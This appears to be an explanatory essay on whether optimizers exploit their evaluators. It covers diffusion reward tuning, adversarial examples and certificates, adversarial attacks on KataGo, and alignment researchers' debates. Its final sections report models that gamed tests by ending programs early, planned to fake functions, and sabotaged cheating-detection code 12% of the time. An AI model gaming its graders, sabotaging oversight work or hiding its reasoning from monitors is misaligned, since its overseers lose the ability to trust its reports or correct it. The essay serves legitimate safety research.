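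Long training makes a weak penalty more dangerous. Algorithms such as PPO limit how far the policy can move in one update, but many small updates can add up to a large change. The KL penalty instead measures the distance from the original model, so it grows as the policy drifts away. Longer training under a strong penalty should only bring the policy closer to the best penalized policy, but without one the policy can keep moving as long as its own samples include some way to raise the score. In the gibberish experiment, training raised the success rate from about 1% to 100%.

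### Image generators

Image generators are an exception to the rule that training doesn't use the evaluator's gradients. Most current ones are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing random noise step by step. Because pixel values are continuous, developers can calculate how a small change to the generator would change the picture, and how that would change the reward. They can't calculate this the same way for text, because each token is a discrete choice.

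*Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes several methods that train generators this way, including ReFL and DRaFT. ReFL stops at a random step, predicts the finished picture and scores the prediction. DRaFT scores the finished picture and passes the gradient back through the steps that produced it. Both learn much faster than ordinary reinforcement learning, but according to the survey, they can produce high-scoring pictures of lower quality.

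*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which introduced DRaFT, also uses the method to generate adversarial images for the prompts "bear", "dog" and "mouse", with "cat" as the target class. The same training method can therefore serve an attacker or a selector, depending on the reward.

Selectors that use these gradients also produce flawed images. *VARD* (2025) reports that passing gradients through the reward model often makes a generator produce nearly identical, poor-quality images. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) describes repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns, and attributes them to applying the same reward at every denoising step.

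The gradients can't be the only cause, though. *PAST* (2026) also finds distorted shapes, lost detail and uniform patterns in generators trained with reinforcement learning. The flawed images usually still depict something, unlike the static that attacks on image classifiers can produce. A trained image generator probably has some of the same protection as a fluent language model, since both start from outputs that make sense.

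Researchers disagree about whether better reward models would solve reward hacking. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) says the DRaFT researchers blamed flaws in existing rewards, but it attributes the problem to maximizing average reward alone. The two sides seem to mean different things by "reward hacking". A generator that keeps drawing one excellent picture has lost variety even if the reward is perfect, and a KL penalty would help. If the picture is bad and still scores highest, the reward model has made an error, and a KL penalty can only make the generator less likely to exploit it.

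## Small perturbations and unbounded search over plans

In RLHF, the KL penalty keeps a policy close to the model it started from. A planner often has no such penalty. Most research on attacks studies the opposite extreme, where the attacker can make only a small change to a single given input.

In the standard version, the attacker receives a random test image x with a known right answer y, and looks for the change δ that will

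maximize loss(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The loss increases as the classifier's answer gets worse. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, for example as its total length or the largest change to any one color value. The permitted images form a "ball" of radius ε around x.

The test counts every label other than y as a mistake, so it assumes that y stays the right answer throughout the ball. This assumption is convenient because one human label then covers a huge number of images, and nobody has to check what the attack produced. Gilmer and colleagues say that the researchers who introduced this measure meant it as a toy problem and hoped its solution would also work elsewhere. But the best defenses train directly on the measure, and they seem not to protect against other kinds of change.

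### Five sets of options for an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five "action spaces", or sets of options that an attacker might have:

| Action space | Starting input | What the result must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Given | Look the same as the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Given | Keep the content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
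| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | Seem real to a person | An advertisement that secretly gives a voice assistant a command |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | Deliver a certain content or function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The small-change rule comes closest to the first row. Well over fifty defense papers used it, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a real attack that required it. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture to evade detection, because viewers don't mind. A popular example in the defense papers was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. The attacker could much more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

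Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole photo by one pixel is hard to see, but usually changes many color values a lot. An attacker may not even need to change anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs and hopes for a mistake. Many defenses lower accuracy on ordinary images, which makes this attack more successful. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended model is a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method are present at least 7.1% of the time.

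This survey is from 2018, and Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic case for the small-change rule could still be found. Ian Goodfellow, one of those colleagues, thinks security depends less on how many errors a classifier makes than on whether attackers can easily find the errors, repeat them and use them against other models. Errors from small changes often meet all three conditions.

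### Where a planner fits

A planner is closest to the last row of the table. It has no original plan that it must preserve. Some planners start from a rough guess and improve it, but nothing forces them to stay near that guess. The available actions and the length of the search determine which plans a planner can reach.

Still, the right answer is "not the owner" whatever the phone thief holds up to the camera, whereas a planner's true value V changes with the plan.

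It's also hard to define a small change to a plan that doesn't affect its value. Changing one turn in a delivery route might add a few seconds or send the van onto the motorway in the wrong direction. Similarly, in the Squiggles experiment, larger changes to a curve's code often changed the right answer.

Testing the plans near a given one also covers very few of the possible plans. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, and only 180 differ from the given one in exactly one action.

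### From the ball to the whole space

An unbounded search space includes the ball of small perturbations, so it contains every error in the ball. An attacker who can search the larger space can therefore do at least as well, given enough time, but a selector may have no reason to choose those errors.

Suppose an evaluator scores ordinary options correctly, but a small change to option x can add up to g(x) points to its score without affecting its value, V(x). A selector that can find all these changes will pick the option with the highest V(x) + g(x). As before, it chooses a bad option over a better one only if g is larger for the bad option by more than the difference in their values.

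If small changes can add 3 points to every option, the best option still wins, but its score is 3 points too high. If they can add 3 points to some options but only 1 to others, the selector loses at most 2 points of value. In both cases, an attacker can submit a worthless option with 3 extra points.

This reassurance fails if scores have a ceiling. A classifier's confidence can't exceed 100%, so if a small change can raise any picture's score to nearly 100%, the worst pictures gain the most, and the selector can no longer use the score to pick the best one. White-box attacks on ordinary image classifiers come close to this. Whether errors inside the ball would mislead a planner therefore depends on how evenly they are spread and whether the planner's search can find them, and showing that one input has an error nearby doesn't establish either.

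### What a certificate covers

The reverse inference is that if a defense works inside the ball, the evaluator is safe to search against. The strongest defenses come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that the classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of the original. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and can certify at that distance.

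Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, improve on the randomized smoothing of Cohen and colleagues, which labels many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Ordinary networks do badly on noisy images, so DensePure first cleans each copy with a diffusion model. It repeats the cleaning 40 times with different random choices, classifies the results and takes the most common label. On ImageNet, it achieved these results:

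| Certified distance | Accuracy at distance 0 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.0% | 77.8% |
| 1.0 | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 1.5 | 80.2% | 54.6% |
| 2.0 | 67.8% | 42.2% |
| 3.0 | 67.8% | 25.8% |

(The middle column varies because certifying larger distances takes more noise, which lowers accuracy.)

These distances are very small. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three color values by 1 each, which is a distance of √3, or about 1.73. Adding a white square of 10 × 10 pixels to a black background is a distance of √300, or about 17.3. The square covers only 0.15% of a 256 × 256 image, but this distance is nearly six times the largest in the table.

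Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build a network whose output can't change quickly as its input changes. If moving the input by any distance d changes the output by at most K · d, the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most K. Suppose a network gives one label for positive outputs and another for negative ones. If its output is 0.6 and K is 1, no change to the input shorter than 0.6 can alter the label.

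The paper's largest network, with 2 billion parameters, was 41.0% accurate on unaltered ImageNet images and had a certified accuracy of 22.4% at distance 1, compared with 14.2% for the earlier network of this kind used for comparison. A version trained for a much smaller distance, 36/255 (about 0.14), was 57.0% accurate on unaltered images and had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at that distance.

DensePure's 67.0% at distance 1 is much higher, but the two results aren't directly comparable. DensePure estimates its votes from random samples, so its guarantee holds only with high probability, while the guarantee from Hu and colleagues is deterministic. DensePure's classifier was also trained on a much larger image collection. Smoothing has improved since DensePure. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports higher certified accuracy than diffusion-based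 methods, especially at large distances, with far less computation.

None of these certificates rules out errors outside the ball. Gilmer and colleagues looked for such errors in a well-known defense for handwritten digits, which had no certificate but had survived many attacks within its limit of 0.3 per pixel. When they changed only the background of each image, accuracy fell to 0%. In a second attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and it took a median of six tries to cause a mistake.

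A larger radius wouldn't solve this problem, because a ball wide enough to contain the background changes would also contain pictures of other digits. A classifier certified for that ball would have to give some 3s and 8s the same label.

A Lipschitz bound holds at any distance, but it allows a larger change in the score the farther the search goes. If scores run from 0 to 10 and the Lipschitz constant K is 1, the bound doesn't restrict the score of a plan more than 10 units away from anything the developers have tested.

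### Attacking a Go program

Attacks on programs that play the board game Go are the best-studied case of adversarial search over long sequences of actions. An attacker may play any legal move and doesn't have to stay close to a normal game. The games are also long. Six sample games on the project page *Adversarial policies in Go* last between 345 and 385 moves.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. One part of its neural network suggests moves and another estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Researchers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best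 human players.

They trained a second program, the adversary, as follows:

1. The adversary starts with a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, so that it doesn't simply imitate KataGo.
2. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can run this network on any position but can't see its weights or gradients.
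3. It begins with an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version or one that searches more.

Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When Wang and colleagues added a rule against passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

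Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attack. The new adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. Trained with just under 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo had 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

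The adversary loses even to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. KataGo wins only about 3% of these games, so its estimate is too high by about 96 percentage points.

### Defended versions of KataGo

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. This soon stopped the original adversary. But after more training against the new versions, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

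Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defenses. The first was the developers' own, with more training and more ring positions. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of network that KataGo uses. They then trained new attackers against each one:

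| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, different attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program, different attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

In the attack in the second row, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and the rules then prevented it from recapturing a stone. The other attacks were all variations on the ring. People see little difference between these variations and can defend against all of them, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next.

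The defenses did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the attacker in the first row won 27% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits, and the attack in the fifth row won 4% at 4,096 visits. Stopping a known attack also took relatively little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. As with the image defenses, though, success against known attacks didn't predict success against an attacker who could adapt.

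### Who is the selector in these games?

The adversary is rewarded for winning, not for getting a high score from KataGo's evaluator. The adversary is an attacker because it is too weak to win by good play and so has to look for positions that KataGo misjudges.

The selector in these games is KataGo, which chooses the moves that look best after its search. It trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor, almost entirely against itself, without learning to judge the rings correctly. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to remove the errors that are easy to exploit, leaving ones that are hard to find. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration. Many people had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. So an evaluator can have a very large error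 that a selector rarely runs into during years of ordinary use.

But once the adversary had steered the game toward a ring, KataGo itself chose the losing moves. A selector may therefore be at much greater risk when someone else controls part of the sequence. A planner acting alone would have to reach such a situation through its own choices, and the Go experiments don't measure how often that happens.

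More search also made KataGo harder to beat, whereas drawing more samples in best-of-n can make the result worse. The difference is probably that KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go, so looking further ahead correctly shows what follows from a move. A planner that relies on a learned world model lacks this advantage because the model's predictions can also be wrong.

### What applies to plans

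*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), also from FAR.AI, applies the research on images and Go to "helper" models that developers use to train or check a more important AI system. It expects a system that trains against a helper to exploit the helper's errors, even if the "adversary" is only a simple training algorithm. (It gives two of DensePure's distances as 0.5/255 and 1.5/255, but they are 0.5 and 1.5.)

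The Go results support part of this argument. They show that an evaluator can be far better than any person on ordinary inputs and still make enormous errors, and that an attacker can find these errors in long sequences of actions without using gradients. A human expert who had studied the adversary's games beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. Some of the errors also transfer to other strong programs. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A similar second evaluator may therefore miss the same error, as with the photos in ImageNet-A.

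An image attack shows that an error lies close to a particular photo, but a planner doesn't start from a particular plan, so the highest-scoring plan it finds may be far from anything familiar. People can see what is wrong with KataGo's rings, so a person who reviews a plan might also notice a mistake that the evaluator missed, although this gets harder as plans get longer.

Certified distances are the least useful of these results for a planner. A certificate shows that the evaluator's answer won't change near one input, but a planner compares plans that are far apart and differ in true value. A guarantee for a planner would have to limit how much the evaluator can overrate one reachable plan compared with another.

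## Is an optimizer an adversary?

AI alignment researchers have argued for years about whether to treat an optimizer as an attacker. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that a training algorithm doesn't want anything and isn't trying to trick its developers. They disagree about how much safety this provides, and about whether training will eventually produce a system that works against its developers.

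### Finding loopholes without looking for them

*Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* compares AI alignment to computer security. It is the written version of a talk that Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, gave at Google in 2017. Suppose a program has a dozen weaknesses, none of them serious in ordinary use. An attacker may find all twelve and chain them, causing a failure that would never happen by accident. Soares worries that a search through a very large space can similarly lead to strange situations that the designers never considered, because the highest-scoring options are often extreme. He says he isn't predicting that AI systems will be hostile.

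Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit worked as a radio, picking up an oscillating signal from nearby equipment, and didn't use the capacitor on the chip. The algorithm found this design because it scored well and the search could reach it, not because the algorithm intended to cheat.

The chain of twelve weaknesses is harder to find by accident. If each weakness appears independently in one option out of ten, all twelve appear together in one option out of a trillion, so best-of-n has practically no chance of drawing such an option. As in the example with 40 yes-or-no choices, a hill-climber can collect the weaknesses one at a time only if each adds to the score. An attacker who understands the program can work out the chain even if they don't. So Soares's comparison holds for a selector if each error raises the score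 on its own, or if the selector can reason about the system it is exploiting.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, develops the comparison in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a philanthropist and a computer security professional. He describes a difference between the two fields in *AI safety mindset*, where he writes that the AI shouldn't be an adversary at all if everything goes right. To achieve this, developers have to ask whether the AI might find some clever, unexpected way to get more of whatever it maximizes. He suggests imagining that the AI knew everything and could do anything. If it would then cause harm, its design is wrong, even if the real system is too weak to do so. He compares building such a system and then trying to contain it to building a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

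Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, thinks the problem starts with extreme searches that find loopholes, and that hostile AI is a likely result of handling such searches badly. He cites *Optimization Amplifies*, by his colleague Scott Garrabrant, which begins with a number puzzle. The number 82,000 consists entirely of 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5 (in base 5 it is 10111000). The puzzle is whether any number above 1 has this property in every base from 2 to 6. Garrabrant writes that a mathematician might call this an open problem, while a scientist might say that there is clearly no such number.

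The scientist's answer rests on probability. About 2ᵏ numbers with k digits in base 6 use only 0s and 1s. If their digits in bases 3, 4 and 5 behave like random digits, each is a 0 or a 1 with probability 2/3, 2/4 or 2/5 respectively. The expected number of solutions with k digits is then roughly 0.15ᵏ, or less than 10⁻⁸⁰ for k = 100. That is enough confidence for most purposes, but Garrabrant argues that it isn't enough under strong optimization, which can turn a tiny probability of failure into a large one. He says this is true of any optimization, adversarial or not.

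Best-of-n selection can make a rare flaw up to n times as likely, which partly supports him. But a selector picks a flawed option only if it outscores the unflawed ones, and a developer can't tell from a small probability alone whether a flawed option can do that.

### A technique that works 99% of the time

Quintin Pope thinks comparing AI alignment to computer security is misleading. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will adapt until it blocks almost none. But if an alignment technique produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time, Pope argues, it will keep doing so, because gradient descent doesn't change its own tendencies to defeat the technique. He grants that users attack chatbots after release, but points out that a chatbot doesn't try to jailbreak itself.

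This seems right about the failure Pope describes, a training run that goes wrong by chance, but it doesn't apply to an evaluator that judges 99% of answers correctly. A policy trained on the evaluator's scores produces more of whatever scores highest, so the evaluator may be wrong about far more than 1% of the trained policy's answers.

Even if only 1% of runs produce a flawed model, the chance of ending up with one can rise if developers train many models and keep the one that does best on their tests. If flawed models outscored good ones, picking the best of 20 runs would yield a flawed model 18% of the time. If flawed models scored lower, testing would help remove them.

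Pope suggests several ways to turn a 99% success rate into nearly 100%, such as training several models and having them check one another. If three models each fail independently 1% of the time, at least two of them fail together about 0.03% of the time. Soares describes a similar practice at NASA, where three teams write the same software and the deployed system follows the majority. But trained models don't always fail independently. Classifiers tested on ImageNet-A, for example, shared errors.

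One reply to Pope is that, although the training algorithm is neutral, developers still have to choose what it optimizes and what data it learns from, and most choices might produce an AI that isn't aligned. On this view, the time for caution is before training starts. Pope doesn't consider making these choices an adversarial problem either, and thinks researchers have made enormous progress on it. He says that models first trained on large amounts of text already tend to generalize as their developers intended.

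RLHF experiments give both sides some support, because starting from a fluent language model prevents most gibberish but not overlong or flattering answers.

### Low failure rates without an enemy

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agrees that powerful AI systems need very low failure rates. A random failure could create an AI that works against its developers, and the failure would then be hard to correct. But he says the developers have no adversary until that happens. He would rather prevent powerful adversaries from arising than defend against them.

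Yudkowsky has the same aim but expects it to be much harder to achieve. He wants methods that would stay safe even if a system turned out to be far more capable than its developers intended. Shah agrees this is desirable but thinks it would take a lot more time and effort, which developers may not have.

Shah also expects advanced AI systems to avoid extremes. He argues that a system that rigidly pursued a simple goal would keep breaking common-sense rules and would fail long before it reached human-level intelligence. If a system were instead uncertain about its goal, it would have reason to avoid strange outcomes, since these tend to be good for only a few of the goals it might have.

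For example, suppose a system assigns equal probability to five goals and picks the option with the highest average score. An ordinary option scores 6 on every goal. A strange option scores 10 on one goal and 0 on the others, so it averages 2 and the system picks the ordinary one. But if scores have no upper limit and the strange option scores 100 on that goal, it averages 20 and the system picks it instead.

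Uncertainty also doesn't help if all five goals overrate the same option. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores of three image classifiers, and sometimes all three overrated the same image. Shah's argument therefore works best if scores have a limit and the possible goals have different errors.

Shah says his argument assumes gradual progress. He hopes that AI systems will cause some smaller failures first, which would show developers what to look for. If he expected a sudden jump in capabilities, he would be much less optimistic. Yudkowsky expects such a jump. A sudden increase in search power could also let a selector start finding a rare flaw before developers have had any warning from milder failures.

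### Ability and incentive

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Adam Gleave and other researchers at FAR.AI consider a main AI system and its "helper", the model that developers use to train or check it. They rate the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper's errors, and describe these ratings as subjective.

| Alignment method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
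|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, such as RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge an AI's work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning, which copies human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial tests | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

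The main system's ability to exploit the helper depends on how much computing power it can use and how much it knows about the helper. Its incentive is high if the helper's output is the training signal, because exploiting the helper then directly improves the main system's score. This is true even if the system doesn't want anything, since the "adversary" may just be gradient descent.

Imitation learning gives a system little incentive to find an evaluator's errors because the system only has to match its examples, but its abilities also stop at about the human level. IDA tries to go further by letting a model that imitates people question copies of itself. The model has an incentive to avoid questions that would make the copies fail, but it also has information about their weaknesses, and one bad answer could spread through the rest of the process.

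An auditing tool only inspects the main system and gives it no training signal. But if developers stop or change training runs because of what the tool reports, repeated tries can get flawed models past it even when nothing is trying to fool it. Suppose that a tool catches 90% of flawed models and never rejects a good one, and that developers start over until a model passes. If half of all runs produce flawed models, about 9% of the models that pass are flawed. If 99% of runs do, the figure is about 91%.

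The table's high rating for RLHF fits the experiments, in which policies often exploited their reward models. But the "incentive" column doesn't distinguish a selector's goal from an attacker's, and that distinction made a large difference in the experiment by Bukharin and colleagues.

The ratings also don't show which errors the main system can reach. For example, an RLHF policy can reach an overlong essay far more easily than high-scoring gibberish.

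### The argument from faces

Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. If an AI's goals left out just one of them, such as the dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with repetitions of the same perfect moment. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) answers that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. Almost none of the generated faces on thispersondoesnotexist.com look deformed. Grace thinks that if AI can learn human values as well as it has learned faces, it might carry them out better than a person would.

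Soares replied that an AI may have learned what a face is, but if you ask it for the most facelike image possible, the result doesn't look very human. The website shows typical samples, while a planner looks for whatever scores highest.

Experiments with image classifiers support Soares on this point. The classifiers gave high "starfish" scores to an image without a starfish's shape and high "cat" scores to images that looked like static.

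Someone then objected that the most facelike image should be the one the generator assigns the highest probability. Setting all of the generator's random inputs to zero produces roughly that image, and it is an ordinary face. But this method only finds something very typical, and people will often want AI systems to find plans that are better than typical, just as someone who wants an excellent essay doesn't want the most typical one.

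Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, distinguish two kinds of small error. In the first, the score of every option is within ε of its true value. The highest-scoring option is then at most 2ε worse than the best one, however hard the search. This follows from the condition for a selector to prefer a bad option *a* to a good option *b*:

V(*b*) − V(*a*) < X(*a*) − X(*b*) ≤ 2ε.

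The other kind of error is small on average but large for some options. A score might be almost perfect in familiar situations but completely wrong about a plan that tampers with the sensors so that everything looks fine. Such an error hardly affects the results of a test on typical options, but a strong search may find it.

The website's generator complicates this debate because its training involved optimizing against an evaluator. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real photographs. The first learns to fool the second, but the second also keeps learning, from the latest fakes and real faces. One participant predicted that if the second network stopped learning, the first would start to produce strange images that exploit the second's errors.

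That would make the faces an example of successful retraining rather than of a fixed evaluator staying accurate during a search. The retraining works because there are many real photographs to learn from. Jenner and Treutlein point out that nobody has examples of superhuman performance to train on. Ronny Fernandez adds that people are excellent at recognizing faces but much worse at recognizing a good future, so their labels might repeat the evaluator's error.

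Another proposal combines the two approaches, using a score to guide a generator that already produces realistic images. This is similar to the KL penalty in RLHF, and it limits which errors the search can reach. But it gives up some quality to keep the results typical. That matters little for faces, but a plan for solving a very hard problem may have to be unlike anything people have tried. A defender of the proposal answered that the generator could be retrained on its own plans to learn to produce new ones. But this retraining would also move it away from the examples that had kept it realistic.

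### Agents that avoid fooling themselves

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks much of this problem comes from a bad design. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would rate as hard work.

At first both versions of the boy behave well. As the first boy gets smarter, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that plans involving the teacher get slightly better ratings. Eventually he finds strange scribbles that would make her give a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second boy has no reason to look for them, because they wouldn't help him work hard.

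Turner concludes that developers shouldn't build agents that care only about an evaluator's rating, since he doubts that any evaluator would withstand a very capable agent of this kind. In his view, an agent's values influence its decisions but aren't a score it tries to maximize, so they can be imperfect without causing a disaster. He also argues that an agent that understands its own thinking would avoid situations likely to mislead it. Pope similarly says that torture could probably make anyone act badly, but that people take care not to be tortured.

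The second boy can still overrate a plan by mistake. Turner accepts this, but expects the optimizer's curse to be mild because such an agent considers only a few sensible plans. If the plans are equally good and the errors in rating them are normally distributed, the highest-rated of five plans is overrated by an average of 1.16 standard deviations, and the highest-rated of a million by 4.86. Turner's argument therefore relies on a different goal, a weaker search and a limited set of plans.

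Shah asks where the few sensible plans come from. If the agent is very capable, the process that generates them must already select strongly, so counting only the final candidates may greatly understate the amount of search.

He also thinks the agent's values could be wrong from the start, and this objection is harder to answer. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds but accidentally reward it for a plan that only produces pictures of diamonds. The AI may come to value the pictures, and then it has no reason to avoid making them. In the notation U = V + X, some of the error X in the developers' score has become part of what the AI wants.

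Turner replies that values don't have to be exactly right. A person's love of candy consists of many small habits, and losing one doesn't end it. Shah agrees, but says he is worried about an AI that strongly wants the wrong thing, not one that is missing a small part of the right thing.

Turner's argument is about how a trained agent makes decisions, and he says it isn't about using an evaluator during training. It therefore doesn't conflict with the evidence that RLHF exploits reward models. An agent of the kind he describes might never try to fool itself, but its developers would still need a training signal good enough to give it the right values.

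### When training produces an attacker

Pope accepts that a misaligned AI could become an adversary. But he says that possibility doesn't make today's training adversarial, and he doubts that gradient descent will create a system that deliberately manipulates its own training.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, a 2024 post by quetzal_rainbow, argues that the conflict begins earlier. Developers make assumptions about the training process and data, for example that their tests cover everything important. If an assumption is false, an AI smarter than the developers may find out. The developers want the AI to behave as if the assumption were true, but training pushes it to act on the truth.

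Optimization can find an evaluator's errors without anyone being hostile. But training pushes the AI to act on a false assumption only if doing so raises its reward. If the tests have a gap, for example, skipping the untested work can raise the reward by leaving more time for the rest.

Some models already reason about their graders. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a model they had trained on programming tasks. It learned to end a program before all the tests had run and still get credit. Its written reasoning sometimes contained the plan. In one case, it considered what the tests were likely to check and thought about faking that part instead of writing a difficult function.

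A model that understands the tests may find exploits that blind search would miss. Suppose an exploit takes twelve steps, and each happens by accident one time in ten. Training will practically never sample all twelve together, so it can't reinforce them. But a model that understands the tests might write the whole exploit in one attempt out of a hundred. Training would then sample it within a few hundred attempts and could quickly make it common.

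The KL penalty would also offer less protection. If a policy always does something the original model did once in a trillion attempts, the divergence is 27.6 nats, compared with only 4.6 nats if the original model did it once in a hundred.

The training algorithm is still a selector here, because it rewards a high score however the model gets it. But it may reinforce a habit of looking for the grader's mistakes. A policy with this habit can look for a new exploit after developers fix the old one, which a policy that has learned only one exploit can't do. Reading the model's reasoning could help developers notice the habit, but training can remove the evidence, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed.

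Even so, a model that fakes a difficult function isn't quite an attacker. It may only be optimizing for a high score, and might have written an honest solution if that had been easier. Reasoning about a monitor also doesn't always lead to cheating, as the OpenAI excerpt about the instruction not to use code showed.

Anthropic reported a clearer case in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The researchers had supplied the tricks and chosen tasks vulnerable to them, so the 12% doesn't estimate how often this would happen after ordinary training.

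When researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior didn't appear. Rewarding a model for exploiting errors may therefore have very different effects depending on what the model learns from it. The model may go no further if it learns that finding loopholes is part of the task, but it may start to attack other evaluators if it learns that it is the kind of system that cheats.
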